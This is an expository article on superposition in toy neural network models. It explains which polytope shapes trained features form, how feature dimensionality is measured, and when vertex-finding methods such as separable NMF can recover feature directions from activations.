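# Polytope arrangements of features in toy models of superposition, and when vertex finding can recover them

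## The toy model and the idea of finding features as vertices

In neural networks, superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain spot in a photograph. In the usual account, each feature has a direction, and when the property is present, the network adds a vector in that direction to its internal state. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them also picks up a little of the others.

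Much of the evidence on how feature directions are arranged comes from a network small enough to inspect by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained this network on synthetic data, so they knew every feature in advance and could look up its direction after training.

### The toy model

The input is a vector x with n entries, and each entry is one feature. Entry x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. Write p = 1 − S for the probability that the feature is active. (The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, as Elhage and colleagues admit, and in most of their experiments all features have the same S.)

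A matrix W with m rows and n columns, m being smaller than n, squeezes the input into the hidden activation

h = Wx = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n.

Column w_i is the feature direction of feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network uses the same matrix to compress the features and to reconstruct them, so it reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with w_i. The dot product of w_i with another feature's vector w_j measures the interference between the two features. The bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it has not stored, and a slightly negative bias cuts off small amounts of interference.

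Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i is the weight on errors in feature i. In one early experiment Elhage and colleagues took n = 20, m = 5 and I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature counted 30 percent less than the one before.

Without the ReLU this network would be of little interest, because it would store the m most important features and drop the rest. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the features are independent with equal variance v, and let the bias absorb their averages. The expected loss of the linear version is then

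v Σ_i I_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² ].

The first term in the bracket shrinks as the length of w_i approaches 1, which is the benefit of representing the feature. The second is the penalty for interference. If two equally important features share a single dimension, w_1 and w_2 are numbers a and b, and the two brackets add up to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)². This sum is never below 1, and the network can reach 1 by storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. Storing both at full strength, with a = 1 and b = −1, gives 2. In general, WᵀW has rank at most m, and the best rank-m approximation to the identity matrix keeps the m most important features. Ties in importance allow other solutions that are equally good.

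With the ReLU back in place, the arrangement a = 1, b = −1 makes errors only when both features are active at once. When only feature 1 is active, the reading for feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. For features that are simply on or off, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected error of 2p² for this pair, against p for a network that stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found two features at right angles on dense data, two opposite pairs at 80 percent sparsity, and a pentagon at 90 percent.

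### Looking for the directions from outside

Suppose we have only a long list of hidden activation vectors h, and want to recover the columns of W without seeing W or the inputs x. In a toy model, we can easily check the answer against W. We can't do this for the features of a large network, which is why we test recovery methods on toy models.

The network reads a feature's value from h given the feature directions, whereas the observer has to identify the directions from samples of h. Shi and colleagues point out that success at reading the values does not imply that the data determine the directions. Standard statistical methods will not identify them. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, returns at most m directions, all at right angles, but the observer wants n overlapping ones.

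Another useful property is that feature values are never negative. Every h is therefore a sum of feature directions with non-negative weights, and sets of such sums have corners and edges.

The easiest case to picture is two features in two dimensions without superposition, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). The hidden activation is (x_1, x_2), and with enough samples the data fill a square with corners 0, w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2.

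A mixture of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The convex hull of the data is the set of all mixtures of the data points, which is also the smallest convex set that contains them. A vertex, or extreme point, is a point of the hull that is not a mixture of other points in the hull. Here the hull is the full square, which has four vertices. The cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of the feature directions, with no requirement that the weights sum to one. In this example it is the upper-right quadrant of the plane. Its two edges, the half-lines from the origin through w_1 and w_2, are its extreme rays, which means that no non-negative combination of other rays in the cone produces them.

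An observer who takes the two edges recovers both features, but one who collects the corners of the square also gets 0 and w_1 + w_2, which are not features. The corner at 0 is the empty input and is easy to discard, but w_1 + w_2 is as sharp a corner as w_1 and w_2, even though it is a sum of features. A corner like this is a spurious vertex. It shows up even in modest samples. With p = 0.1, about 10 inputs in 1,000 have both features active. Roughly half of those land beyond the line joining w_1 to w_2, and the outermost of them become corners of the data.

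Working with the cone removes this false corner, because only the direction of each point matters. If we divide each non-zero h by the sum of its coordinates, the point (0.6, 0.2) moves to (0.75, 0.25), the corner (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5), and all the data end up on the segment between w_1 and w_2, with the two features at the ends and their sum in the middle. *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization* (2014) states the general rule that when the data are rescaled onto a flat slice through the cone, the extreme rays become the extreme points of a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. We therefore use "vertex finding" here for both the search for extreme points and the search for extreme rays. The rescaling needs a slice that meets every ray of the cone, which exists only if the cone stays on one side of the origin, as a quadrant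 does.

The data must also include samples on the edges. A sample lies exactly on an edge only when one feature is active and the other is zero, and it is then called a pure sample. At p = 0.1 the two-feature model puts 81 percent of samples at the origin, 18 percent on the edges and 1 percent in the interior, so 1,000 inputs contain about 90 pure samples of each feature. The longest of those 90 has an expected length of about 0.99, so the observer gets the right direction and nearly the right scale. If feature 2 were never active without feature 1, no sample would lie on the vertical axis, and the steepest sample in the data would be a poor estimate of w_2. The assumption that every feature has at least one pure sample in the data is called separability.

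### Satellites, stick figures and the word "soccer"

The idea of finding components as vertices was used in hyperspectral imaging before it was applied to neural networks. A hyperspectral camera records the light from each patch of ground in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. One pixel may cover some grass and some road, and its spectrum is then an average of the two materials' spectra, weighted by area. Because the weights are fractions of the area, they are non-negative and sum to one. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012) explain in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* that the pixels therefore fill a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with the pure materials at its corners, so finding the corners identifies the materials. This works directly if each material has a pure pixel, one that contains nothing else. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*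 (2017) dates the use of that assumption to the 1990s.

The satellite problem is easier than the toy model in one respect, because the fractions of grass and road in a pixel are part of a fixed total. A pixel therefore cannot be all grass and all road at once, and the simplex has no corner for their sum. Independent features have no fixed total, so two of them can be at full strength on the same input, which produces the fourth corner of the square.

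A second line of work, on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), leads to the same geometry. NMF writes a table of non-negative data as the product of two smaller non-negative tables, one holding the ingredients and the other the amounts. It became popular after 1999 for extracting recognisable parts from images. But *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) explains that the problem is NP-hard in general (no fast method is known that always solves it) and that one table often has several quite different factorisations.

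In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden asked when a non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is unique and correct. They recast the problem as a search for a cone with a fixed number of generators that contains all the data and lies inside the positive orthant, the region where every coordinate is zero or more. If the data lie well inside that region, many cones fit, because each can be widened or narrowed slightly, so uniqueness requires data on the boundary. They proved uniqueness for collections of images in which each part has a pixel of its own and the parts appear in all combinations. They then built a set of 256 stick figures, with four limbs in four positions each, and ran published NMF code on it. The code recovered all 16 limb positions but left traces of the torso in several of them, because the torso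 appeared in every image, which violated the theorem's conditions.

The term "separability" goes back to this paper, but later authors often use it differently. Donoho and Stodden meant that each part has its own pixel, a coordinate that responds only to that part. Later authors often swap the rows and columns of the table and require, for each ingredient, a data point that contains only that ingredient. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) use this second definition in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. So does Dorrell (2026) in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which applies it to sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active entries of a learned list of directions. The second definition is the relevant one for hidden activations.

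Text analysis uses the version with coordinates. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) treat a document as a mixture of topics and assume that each topic has an anchor word, which appears with reasonable probability in that topic and almost never in any other. Their example is "soccer" for sports. The points are the words of the dictionary, and the anchor words are the extreme points. The assumption helps because Arora and colleagues had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for separable NMF, although the general problem is intractable.

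### What these problems have in common

All of these applications have fewer ingredients than dimensions. The urban scene Gillis uses as an example has six main materials, while hyperspectral images usually have between 100 and 200 bands. Arora and colleagues consider 50 to 100 topics and a dictionary of thousands or tens of thousands of words. The theorems make the same assumption. Donoho and Stodden's conditions force the generators of the cone to be linearly independent, and Barbarino and colleagues likewise require a matrix of full rank. A toy model in superposition cannot meet this condition, because n vectors in fewer than n dimensions are never linearly independent.

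The other common property is that the cone stays on one side of the origin. Light intensities and word counts cannot be negative, so all the data lie in the positive orthant. In the toy model, the feature values are also non-negative, but the entries of W can have either sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives negative activations as the reason researchers who factor neural activations have mostly turned to semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts non-negative but lets the directions take any sign. If the directions are linearly independent, the cone still stays on one side of the origin, because a combination of them with non-negative weights is zero only when all the weights are zero. With more features than dimensions, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, two opposite directions w and −w in one dimension generate the entire line, which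 has no edge to find.

Vertex finding can still work when there are more features than dimensions. In three dimensions, four feature directions can run along the four slanted edges of a square pyramid with its tip at the origin. The four directions are linearly dependent, but all are extreme rays, so pure samples would reveal every one. In the plane, a cone on one side of the origin has at most two edges, so a third direction between them is not an extreme ray. Whether vertex finding works therefore depends on where training has put the directions and how often each feature is active alone, not just on the numbers of features and dimensions. The question is which of the old conditions still hold for the pairs, triangles, pentagons and other shapes that toy models learn.

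## Working out which arrangement a trained model has learned

Anyone who trains a toy model has its weight matrix W and can determine the arrangement from its columns. However, applying the same rotation O to every column leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so two runs that learned the same pentagon usually have very different weight matrices. When all features have the same importance and sparsity, the order of the columns is also arbitrary. The useful quantities are therefore the lengths of the columns and the dot products between them, which rotation does not change.

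### Lengths, dot products and groups

The lengths show which features the model has stored. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, |w_i|² was close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for a missing one, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. They trained models with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions, and plotted the number of dimensions per stored feature against sparsity. The curve flattened at 1 and again at 1/2. Many arrangements have an average of 1/2, so they had to look at individual features to find that the plateau at 1/2 came from antipodal pairs.

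When features differ in importance, the column lengths can separate sharply. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and S = 0.95, in which each feature was 10 percent less important than the one before. The columns of the 10 least important features shrank almost to zero, and the model stored the other 22. Such near-zero columns are best set aside before looking at angles, because their directions are mostly noise.

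The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product w_i · w_j, so the diagonal holds the squared lengths. Dividing each entry by the lengths of w_i and w_j gives the cosine of the angle between them. The next step is to draw a graph with one node per stored feature and an edge between any two features whose cosine is not zero. No cosine is exactly zero in a trained model, so cosines with an absolute value below some cutoff count as zero. Among the shapes below, the smallest cosine between overlapping features is about 0.14 in absolute value, which makes a cutoff between 0.05 and 0.1 reasonable. If the graph changes a lot as the cutoff moves within that range, the model has probably not settled into a clean arrangement.

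Each connected piece of the graph is an orthogonal block, a group of features that overlap with each other but with no feature outside the group. Elhage and colleagues call these blocks tegum factors, after the tegum product, which builds a polytope by placing smaller ones in mutually perpendicular subspaces.

Two features can have perpendicular directions and still belong to the same block. In the discussion under *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, Jermyn (2022) suggested that perpendicular directions imply separate subspaces. Neel Nanda replied with a counterexample of eight directions spaced evenly around a circle, 45 degrees apart. Each is perpendicular to two of the others, but neighbouring directions overlap all the way round, so the eight form a single block.

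### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The denominator projects every feature direction onto the line through w_i and adds up the squares. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, the only term left is |w_i|² and D_i = 1. Each overlap makes the denominator larger and D_i smaller. (The same quantity goes by the name "feature capacity" in work by Scherlis and others from 2022. Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas agree once the top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by |w_i|².)

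In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, each feature contributes 1 to its own denominator and its partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so D = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has two neighbours at 120 degrees with dot product −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a tetrahedron, each feature has three neighbours with dot product −1/3, so D = 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4. In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees with dot product 0.309 and two at 144 degrees with dot product −0.809, so D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

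Rotating the top face of a cube by 45 degrees gives the eight corners of a square antiprism. From any one corner, the other seven lie at four different angles, and their squared dot products with it add up to 5/3, so D = 1/(1 + 5/3) = 3/8.

| Shape | Features in dimensions | Angles | Dot products, with number of neighbours | Features per dimension | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | 180° | −1 (one) | 2 | 1/2 |
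| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 120° | −1/2 (two) | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 109.5° | −1/3 (three) | 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 72°, 144° | 0.309 (two), −0.809 (two) | 2.5 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 70.5°, 82.1°, 109.5°, 143.6° | 0.333 (two), 0.138 (two), −0.333 (one), −0.805 (two) | 2.67 | 3/8 |

In every row, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Spectral Superposition* for any set of unit vectors that forms a tight frame. A tight frame covers its space evenly, meaning that the squares of the vectors' projections onto any direction add up to the same total. For k unit vectors in d dimensions, that total is k/d. The denominator of D_i is such a total, so D_i = d/k.

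Trained models match the table only approximately. An antiprism can be a little taller or flatter than the turned cube, and the one with all edges equal has D = 0.366 instead of 0.375. Elhage and colleagues also found pentagons that did not lie on the unit circle, because the network had adjusted the vectors' lengths to compensate for its slightly negative bias. D stays the same when all the vectors in a block are scaled by the same factor, but the raw dot products change, so the table's dot products are best compared with the model's cosines.

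### A shape made of two blocks

Five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid (two pyramids joined at the base), with three features in a triangle around the equator of a sphere and one at each pole. The poles are perpendicular to the equator, so the triangle and the antipodal pair are separate blocks. Each feature takes the D of its own block, which is 2/3 for the three in the triangle and 1/2 for the two at the poles. No feature has a D of 3/5, the ratio of dimensions to features. In their scatter plot of D values, Elhage and colleagues saw points at 2/3 and 1/2 and no line at 3/5. Likewise, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2. An octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs, so all six of its features are at 1/2.

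Ivanov and colleagues use the triangular bipyramid as their running example, with rock, paper and scissors as the triangle and heads and tails as the pair. In that order WᵀW is

```
  1    −1/2  −1/2    0     0
−1/2     1   −1/2    0     0
−1/2   −1/2    1     0     0
  0      0     0     1    −1
  0      0     0    −1     1
```

and the two blocks are plain to see. Shuffle the features and the same numbers scatter over the matrix. The graph still finds the blocks, since it does not depend on the order. Ivanov and colleagues propose a different remedy, the matrix WWᵀ, which has only m rows and m columns and which no reordering of the features can change. For the bipyramid its eigenvalues are 3/2, twice, and 2. These are the features per dimension of the triangle and of the pair.

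The eigenvalues are quick to compute, but they can't replace the graph because different arrangements can have the same eigenvalues. Three antipodal pairs in three dimensions have the eigenvalue 2 three times. So do six directions, one along each long diagonal of an icosahedron, where the cosine between any two directions is 0.447 or −0.447. D is also 1/2 for every feature in both arrangements. In the graph, however, the antipodal pairs form three separate pieces, while the icosahedral directions form one.

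### Polytopes as shadows of the axes

WᵀW determines the columns of W up to a rotation or reflection. Choosing the pattern of interference between n features is therefore the same as choosing n points in m dimensions, up to the same transformations. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a correspondence between polytopes and matrices of the form WᵀW. The correspondence also makes it possible to construct the polytopes from what the network has failed to store.

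Three features in three dimensions can each have their own axis. Projecting out the direction (1, 1, 1) removes one dimension and turns the first axis, (1, 0, 0), into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has squared length 2/3. The other two axes give the same numbers in a different order. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −1/3, so their cosine is −1/2 and the three form an equilateral triangle. A cube viewed along its long diagonal shows the same arrangement, with three edges spreading out from the nearest corner at 120 degrees to each other. Scaling the three vectors to length 1 gives the triangle in the table.

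The same step works for any n. Removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from the n axis vectors leaves vectors with squared length 1 − 1/n and pairwise cosine −1/(n − 1), which form a simplex. This gives the antipodal pair for n = 2 and the tetrahedron for n = 4. When features are sparse, removing (1, 1, …, 1) causes the least error of any direction, because it corresponds to all the features being active together, which rarely happens.

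Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the loss with colours by placing red, green and blue at the corners of a triangle in the plane. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) then land on the same point, because they differ by (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), a multiple of the direction lost in mapping to the plane.

The projection that gives the pentagon removes three of five directions, including (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the one that gives the antiprism removes five of eight. Every shape in the table can be made by projecting perpendicular unit vectors in this way and then rescaling the results to length 1. D_i is the squared length of the projected vector before rescaling, which for the triangle is the 2/3 above.

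The sum of all D_i provides a check on the calculation, since a sum above m means there is an error in the code. Ivanov and colleagues prove that D_i never exceeds the squared length of the projection of axis i onto the subspace that the network stores. Those squared lengths add up to the number of stored dimensions, so the sum of all D_i is at most the rank of W, which is at most m. The bipyramid reaches the limit, with 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

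In most trained models, the D_i add up to nearly m, the upper limit. Ivanov and colleagues found this in 3,200 experiments with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with a slight shortfall at high sparsity. They also prove that when the sum is exactly m, the features must split into tight frames in perpendicular subspaces. But a tight frame need not be a neat polytope, and its vectors need not have equal lengths. For instance, a model trained on dense data behaves like the linear model and can store an arbitrary m-dimensional slice of the input. With twice as many features as dimensions, D_i then averages 1/2 without any antipodal pairs. One can recognize this case from the squared lengths, which also average 1/2.

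### Different arrangements with the same D

The formula squares every dot product, so D_i contains no information about signs, which matter for vertex finding. Reversing one direction of the triangle puts the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees but leaves every D_i at 2/3. The original triangle surrounds the origin, so its cone is the whole plane, whereas the cone of the altered one has two edges with the third feature between them. Identifying a block as a triangle therefore requires checking that all three pairwise cosines are negative. Ivanov and colleagues' criterion for a simplex covers this by requiring that the directions sum to zero.

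Training can produce such a case with just two features. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath for a model with two features, one dimension and no bias. On dense data, with both features important, the best weights can be near w_1 = w_2 = 0.71. The features then point the same way, and the network cannot distinguish them. Each feature has D = 1/2, as in an antipodal pair, but their dot product is +1/2 instead of −1.

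A cube and a square antiprism also have the same D, 3/8, as Ivanov and colleagues note. Here the full list of cosines decides the matter. Each corner of a cube has another corner directly opposite, with cosine −1, whereas the lowest cosine in the antiprism is −0.805. A cube would contain four opposite pairs of features and the antiprism contains none. (In the toy models it is the antiprism that turns up.)

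D_i is also a poor guide to column length. A column with a squared length of one in a million still has D_i = 1 if it is perpendicular to all the others. Low values can be ambiguous too. Suppose that two stored features have perpendicular columns of unit length, and a third, barely stored, lies halfway between them with a squared length of 1/7. Its D_i is (1/7)/(1 + 1/7) = 1/8. A feature of full length that shares 20 dimensions evenly with 159 others also has a D_i of 20/160 = 1/8. Only the column length distinguishes the feature that the network has nearly dropped from the one that shares its dimensions with many others.

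### Runs that stop in the wrong place

Training often fails to find the best W, although the discussion so far has assumed that it succeeds. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another. When they trained models with five features in two dimensions, many runs ended in a suboptimal arrangement, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. Finding the best arrangement was much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. For related models with 10 features and a hidden layer of 5 ReLU neurons, they trained 1,000 copies of each model and showed the best one.

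Someone studying which shape a given sparsity favours should keep only the run with the lowest loss, because the optimiser may get stuck in a worse arrangement on any single run. But recovering features from a particular model's activations requires the shape that model learned, even if another run reached a lower loss. Comparisons between runs should use the sorted cosines and the D_i, because the columns of W will differ by a rotation.

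It is also hard to tell from the loss curve when training has finished. In one of Elhage and colleagues' large models, where all features ended up in antipodal pairs, the D_i of some features jumped between values and swapped places during training, and the loss fell suddenly at the same moments. The loss can therefore flatten before the features rearrange again.

Bal found a clear case of under-training while reproducing the results on how superposition depends on sparsity. One control used 20 features in 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension and superposition served no purpose. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of the features looked superposed at S = 0.95, and about 82 percent at S = 0.99. When Bal trained the suspicious models again for 8,000 steps, the superposition disappeared and the loss was close to zero.

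At S = 0.99 a feature is active on one input in a hundred, so its column rarely receives a training signal, and a number of steps that is plenty for denser data is too few. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, with three random seeds per setting, but this finding is easy to check and fits the way the model learns. A control with n = m, trained for the same number of steps at the same sparsity, takes little compute. Any superposition in the control is a sign that the main model also needs more training.

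### More features than the shapes can hold

The rest of Bal's sweep kept 20 hidden dimensions and used 40, 80 and 160 equally important features, at seven sparsities from 0 to 0.99. Bal found no feature with its own dimension at S = 0.8 or above for any of the three feature counts, which agrees with the original work.

At the dense end of the sweep (S = 0), Bal classifies every feature as having a dedicated dimension (D_i above 0.9), even with 160 features. This cannot be right, because the model has 20 dimensions and the D_i add up to at most 20, so no more than 22 features can be above 0.9. The error probably comes from the formula, which Bal prints with w_i in the denominator instead of the unit vector ŵ_i. This divides the original D_i by |w_i|², which makes no difference for unit vectors, but the columns of a dense model are shorter than that. If the model stores a 20-dimensional orthogonal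 projection of the input, Bal's version gives exactly 1 for every feature, whereas the original gives |w_i|², which averages 1/8 for 160 features.

The same detail affects the result at 160 features and S = 0.99. Bal's D_i was about 0.08 for every feature, below the 0.1 threshold for flagging a feature as possibly not stored. Yet the mean squared length was 1.40, longer than a feature with its own dimension would need, and the reconstruction loss was low. The network had stored all 160 features, each overlapping a little with very many others. Bal calls this diffuse sharing and leaves open whether it is a separate phase or a little-studied part of a known one.

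Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 converts it to the original measure and gives about 0.11, close to the 0.125 expected from a perfectly even spread at eight features per dimension. By the original formula, these features would have passed the threshold and counted as superposed. The choice of formula does not change the arrangement itself. In an even spread of 160 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.21 in size, so nearly every feature overlaps with nearly every other and the graph does not separate into blocks. The densest shape in the table holds only 2.67 features per dimension, so a network that packs in eight cannot be a collection of such shapes. Because the table does not list an arrangement for such a model, any test of whether vertex finding can work has to start from the columns of W.

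## Why the loss favours these shapes and how sparsity selects among them

The loss function explains much of how training produces the shapes in the table, even though nothing in the training setup specifies polytopes. In the simplest case, n independent features have the same importance and the same activation probability p, so they differ only in the directions training gives them.

### The loss, by number of active features

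A particular set of k features is active, with all the others at zero, with probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Elhage and colleagues group the expected loss accordingly:

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + …

Here L_k adds up the average loss over all sets of k active features. As p shrinks, L_0 and L_1 dominate. L_0 is the loss on the empty input, where the network outputs ReLU(b), so L_0 = Σ_i ReLU(b_i)². It is zero unless some bias is positive. The geometry therefore enters through the one-active term, which with all importances equal to 1 is

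L_1 = Σ_i ∫ (x − ReLU(|w_i|² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ ReLU((w_i · w_j) x + b_j)² dx,

with x running from 0 to 1. As in the linear loss, the first sum reflects the benefit of representing a feature and the second is the penalty for interference.

The linear penalty, (w_i · w_j)², counts overlaps of either sign, but the ReLU sets negative false readings to zero, as it did for the antipodal pair. With zero bias, negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

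Features in different orthogonal blocks do not affect each other's readings, so the total loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each block. As Elhage and colleagues also point out, small blocks keep the one-active term important even when the input as a whole has many active features. With 400 features and p = 0.01, an input has four active features on average, and only about 7 percent of inputs have exactly one. But within an antipodal pair, inputs with one active feature outnumber those with two by 198 to 1, and within a pentagon the ratio is 49.5 to 1.

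### Charges that stop repelling at a right angle

Suppose the network stores a fixed number of features with unit length, drops the others, and has zero bias. The benefit part of L_1 is then constant. The rest of L_1, up to a factor of 1/3 from averaging x², is the sum of ReLU(w_i · w_j)² over all ordered pairs of stored features. Minimising this sum means spreading points apart on a sphere.

This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electric charges settle on a sphere when they all repel each other. Several of the shapes in toy models are known solutions. The two bipyramids of the previous section are the solutions for five and seven charges, the octahedron is the solution for six, and the square antiprism is the solution for eight.

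Unlike charges, which repel at any distance, two features stop repelling once the angle between them reaches 90 degrees. Three charges on a circle must form an equilateral triangle to minimise their energy, but three features in the plane have an L_1 of zero whenever every pair is at least 90 degrees apart. Many arrangements therefore tie on L_1 alone, including some lopsided triangles and an antipodal pair with a third feature at right angles to it.

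### At most 2m directions without positive overlap

In m dimensions, a network can store at most 2m features without any of them interfering positively.

Take N non-zero vectors, no two of which have a positive dot product, and pick one of them, v. From each other vector u subtract its component along v, which leaves u′ = u − (u · v / |v|²) v. For any two of these,

u′ · t′ = u · t − (u · v)(t · v) / |v|².

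Neither u · v nor t · v is positive, so their product is not negative, and u′ · t′ is at most u · t, which is at most zero. The vector u′ is zero only if u points opposite to v. At most one vector can do that, since two of them would have a positive dot product with each other. So at least N − 2 non-zero vectors remain in m − 1 dimensions, and their dot products with each other are still not positive. Each repetition removes one dimension and at most two vectors. When one dimension is left, it can hold at most two vectors, one positive and one negative, so N is at most 2m.

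If a linear combination of the k vectors in one orthogonal block of such a set is zero, we can move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side, so that both sides have positive weights and equal the same vector z. The squared length of z is the dot product of the two sides. No term in that product is positive, so z = 0 and each side is zero.

Suppose a sum with positive weights equals zero but leaves out part of the block. Its dot product with any omitted vector v_i is zero and has no positive terms, so every term is zero and v_i is perpendicular to every vector in the sum. The block would then split into two perpendicular parts, which contradicts its being one block. The sum must therefore include the whole block, so all the coefficients in the original combination have the same sign. This combination is unique up to scale, because two different ones could be scaled and added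 to cancel a coefficient.

A block of k vectors thus spans either k dimensions or k − 1. If it spans k, it has as many dimensions as features. If it spans k − 1, the vectors point to the corners of a simplex around the origin, which is an antipodal pair for k = 2, a triangle for k = 3 and a tetrahedron for k = 4. The simplex need not be regular. *Simplicial and Conical Decomposition of Positively Spanning Sets* (2020), which studies vectors whose non-negative combinations fill a whole space, includes the same two extremes, the simplex and the "cross" made of opposite pairs along independent lines.

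A simplex block of any size holds one more feature than it has dimensions. A pair uses one dimension to gain that extra feature, a triangle uses two, and a tetrahedron uses three. If the stored features span all m dimensions without positive interference, the number of simplex blocks is therefore the number of features minus m. Six features in three dimensions form three blocks, which must all be pairs. Five features in three dimensions form two blocks, which are either a triangle and a pair, or two pairs with the fifth feature on its own.

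### Which of the free arrangements wins

Inputs with two active features break these ties, but which arrangement wins depends on the features' values. With unit lengths and zero bias, three features in the plane can form an equilateral triangle or a pair plus a lone perpendicular feature. If both active features have the value 1, the losses for the three possible couples add up to 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair arrangement. Averaged over all values between 0 and 1, they add up to 3/8 for the triangle and 1/3 for the pair arrangement, which now does better. It also does better when all three features are active, with an average loss of 1/3 against 1/2. Yet trained models do contain triangles. Either the adjustments that training makes to lengths and biases give the triangle the lower loss, or training sometimes stops in an arrangement that is not the best.

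The advantage of pairs is easier to see when there are far more features than the network can store. As with on-off features, dropping a feature adds loss proportional to p, while storing it opposite another adds loss proportional to p² (here p/3 and p²/3, with zero bias). A network with sparse features therefore lowers its loss by storing two opposite features in each dimension, until it holds 2m features.

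When the model represents more than 2m features, some of them must interfere positively, even when only one is active. The loss added by representing another feature is then proportional to p, as is the loss removed, so greater sparsity does not make the added loss negligible. This may explain why antipodal pairs persist over a wide range of sparsity.

The experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions fits this account. At the plateau where each stored feature takes up 1/2 a dimension, the model stores about 60 features, or 2m, and drops the other 340 or so. Elhage and colleagues report that the total number of features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than m, and that doubling m doubles the number stored.

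When Elhage and colleagues plotted features individually, the D values clustered at the five fractions in the table of shapes, with dropped features at 0. None of the corresponding shapes takes up more than three dimensions, although the model had 30. They suggest that the separation into blocks helps because interference from many features at once could greatly increase the loss. Nobody has proved that training must end in these shapes, and they write that some of the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

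Some evidence supports that caution. Shi and colleagues note that the related model of Scherlis and others, which has a quadratic objective, favours one large block in cases where the ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

### Past the limit: the pentagon

The plane is the easiest place to see what happens beyond 2m, which is four features there. Take unit lengths and zero bias, and add up the loss over inputs in which one feature is active at value 1. (With zero bias every error grows in proportion to x, so averaging over x only divides all the sums by 3.)

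In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with dot product 0.309, and two others at an obtuse angle, which add nothing to the loss. The total loss is 5 × 2 × 0.309² ≈ 0.955. Keeping two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth feature gives a loss of exactly 1, so the pentagon's loss is lower by less than 5 percent.

With six features, neighbours in a hexagon are 60 degrees apart and have a dot product of 1/2, so the loss is 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3. Keeping a pentagon and dropping the sixth feature gives a loss of about 1.955, and keeping two pairs and dropping two features gives 2. A heptagon gives about 5.4. By this calculation, a network with two hidden dimensions should store five sparse features however many there are. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a blog post by an independent researcher, presents a similar derivation by Tom Henighan that also gives five.

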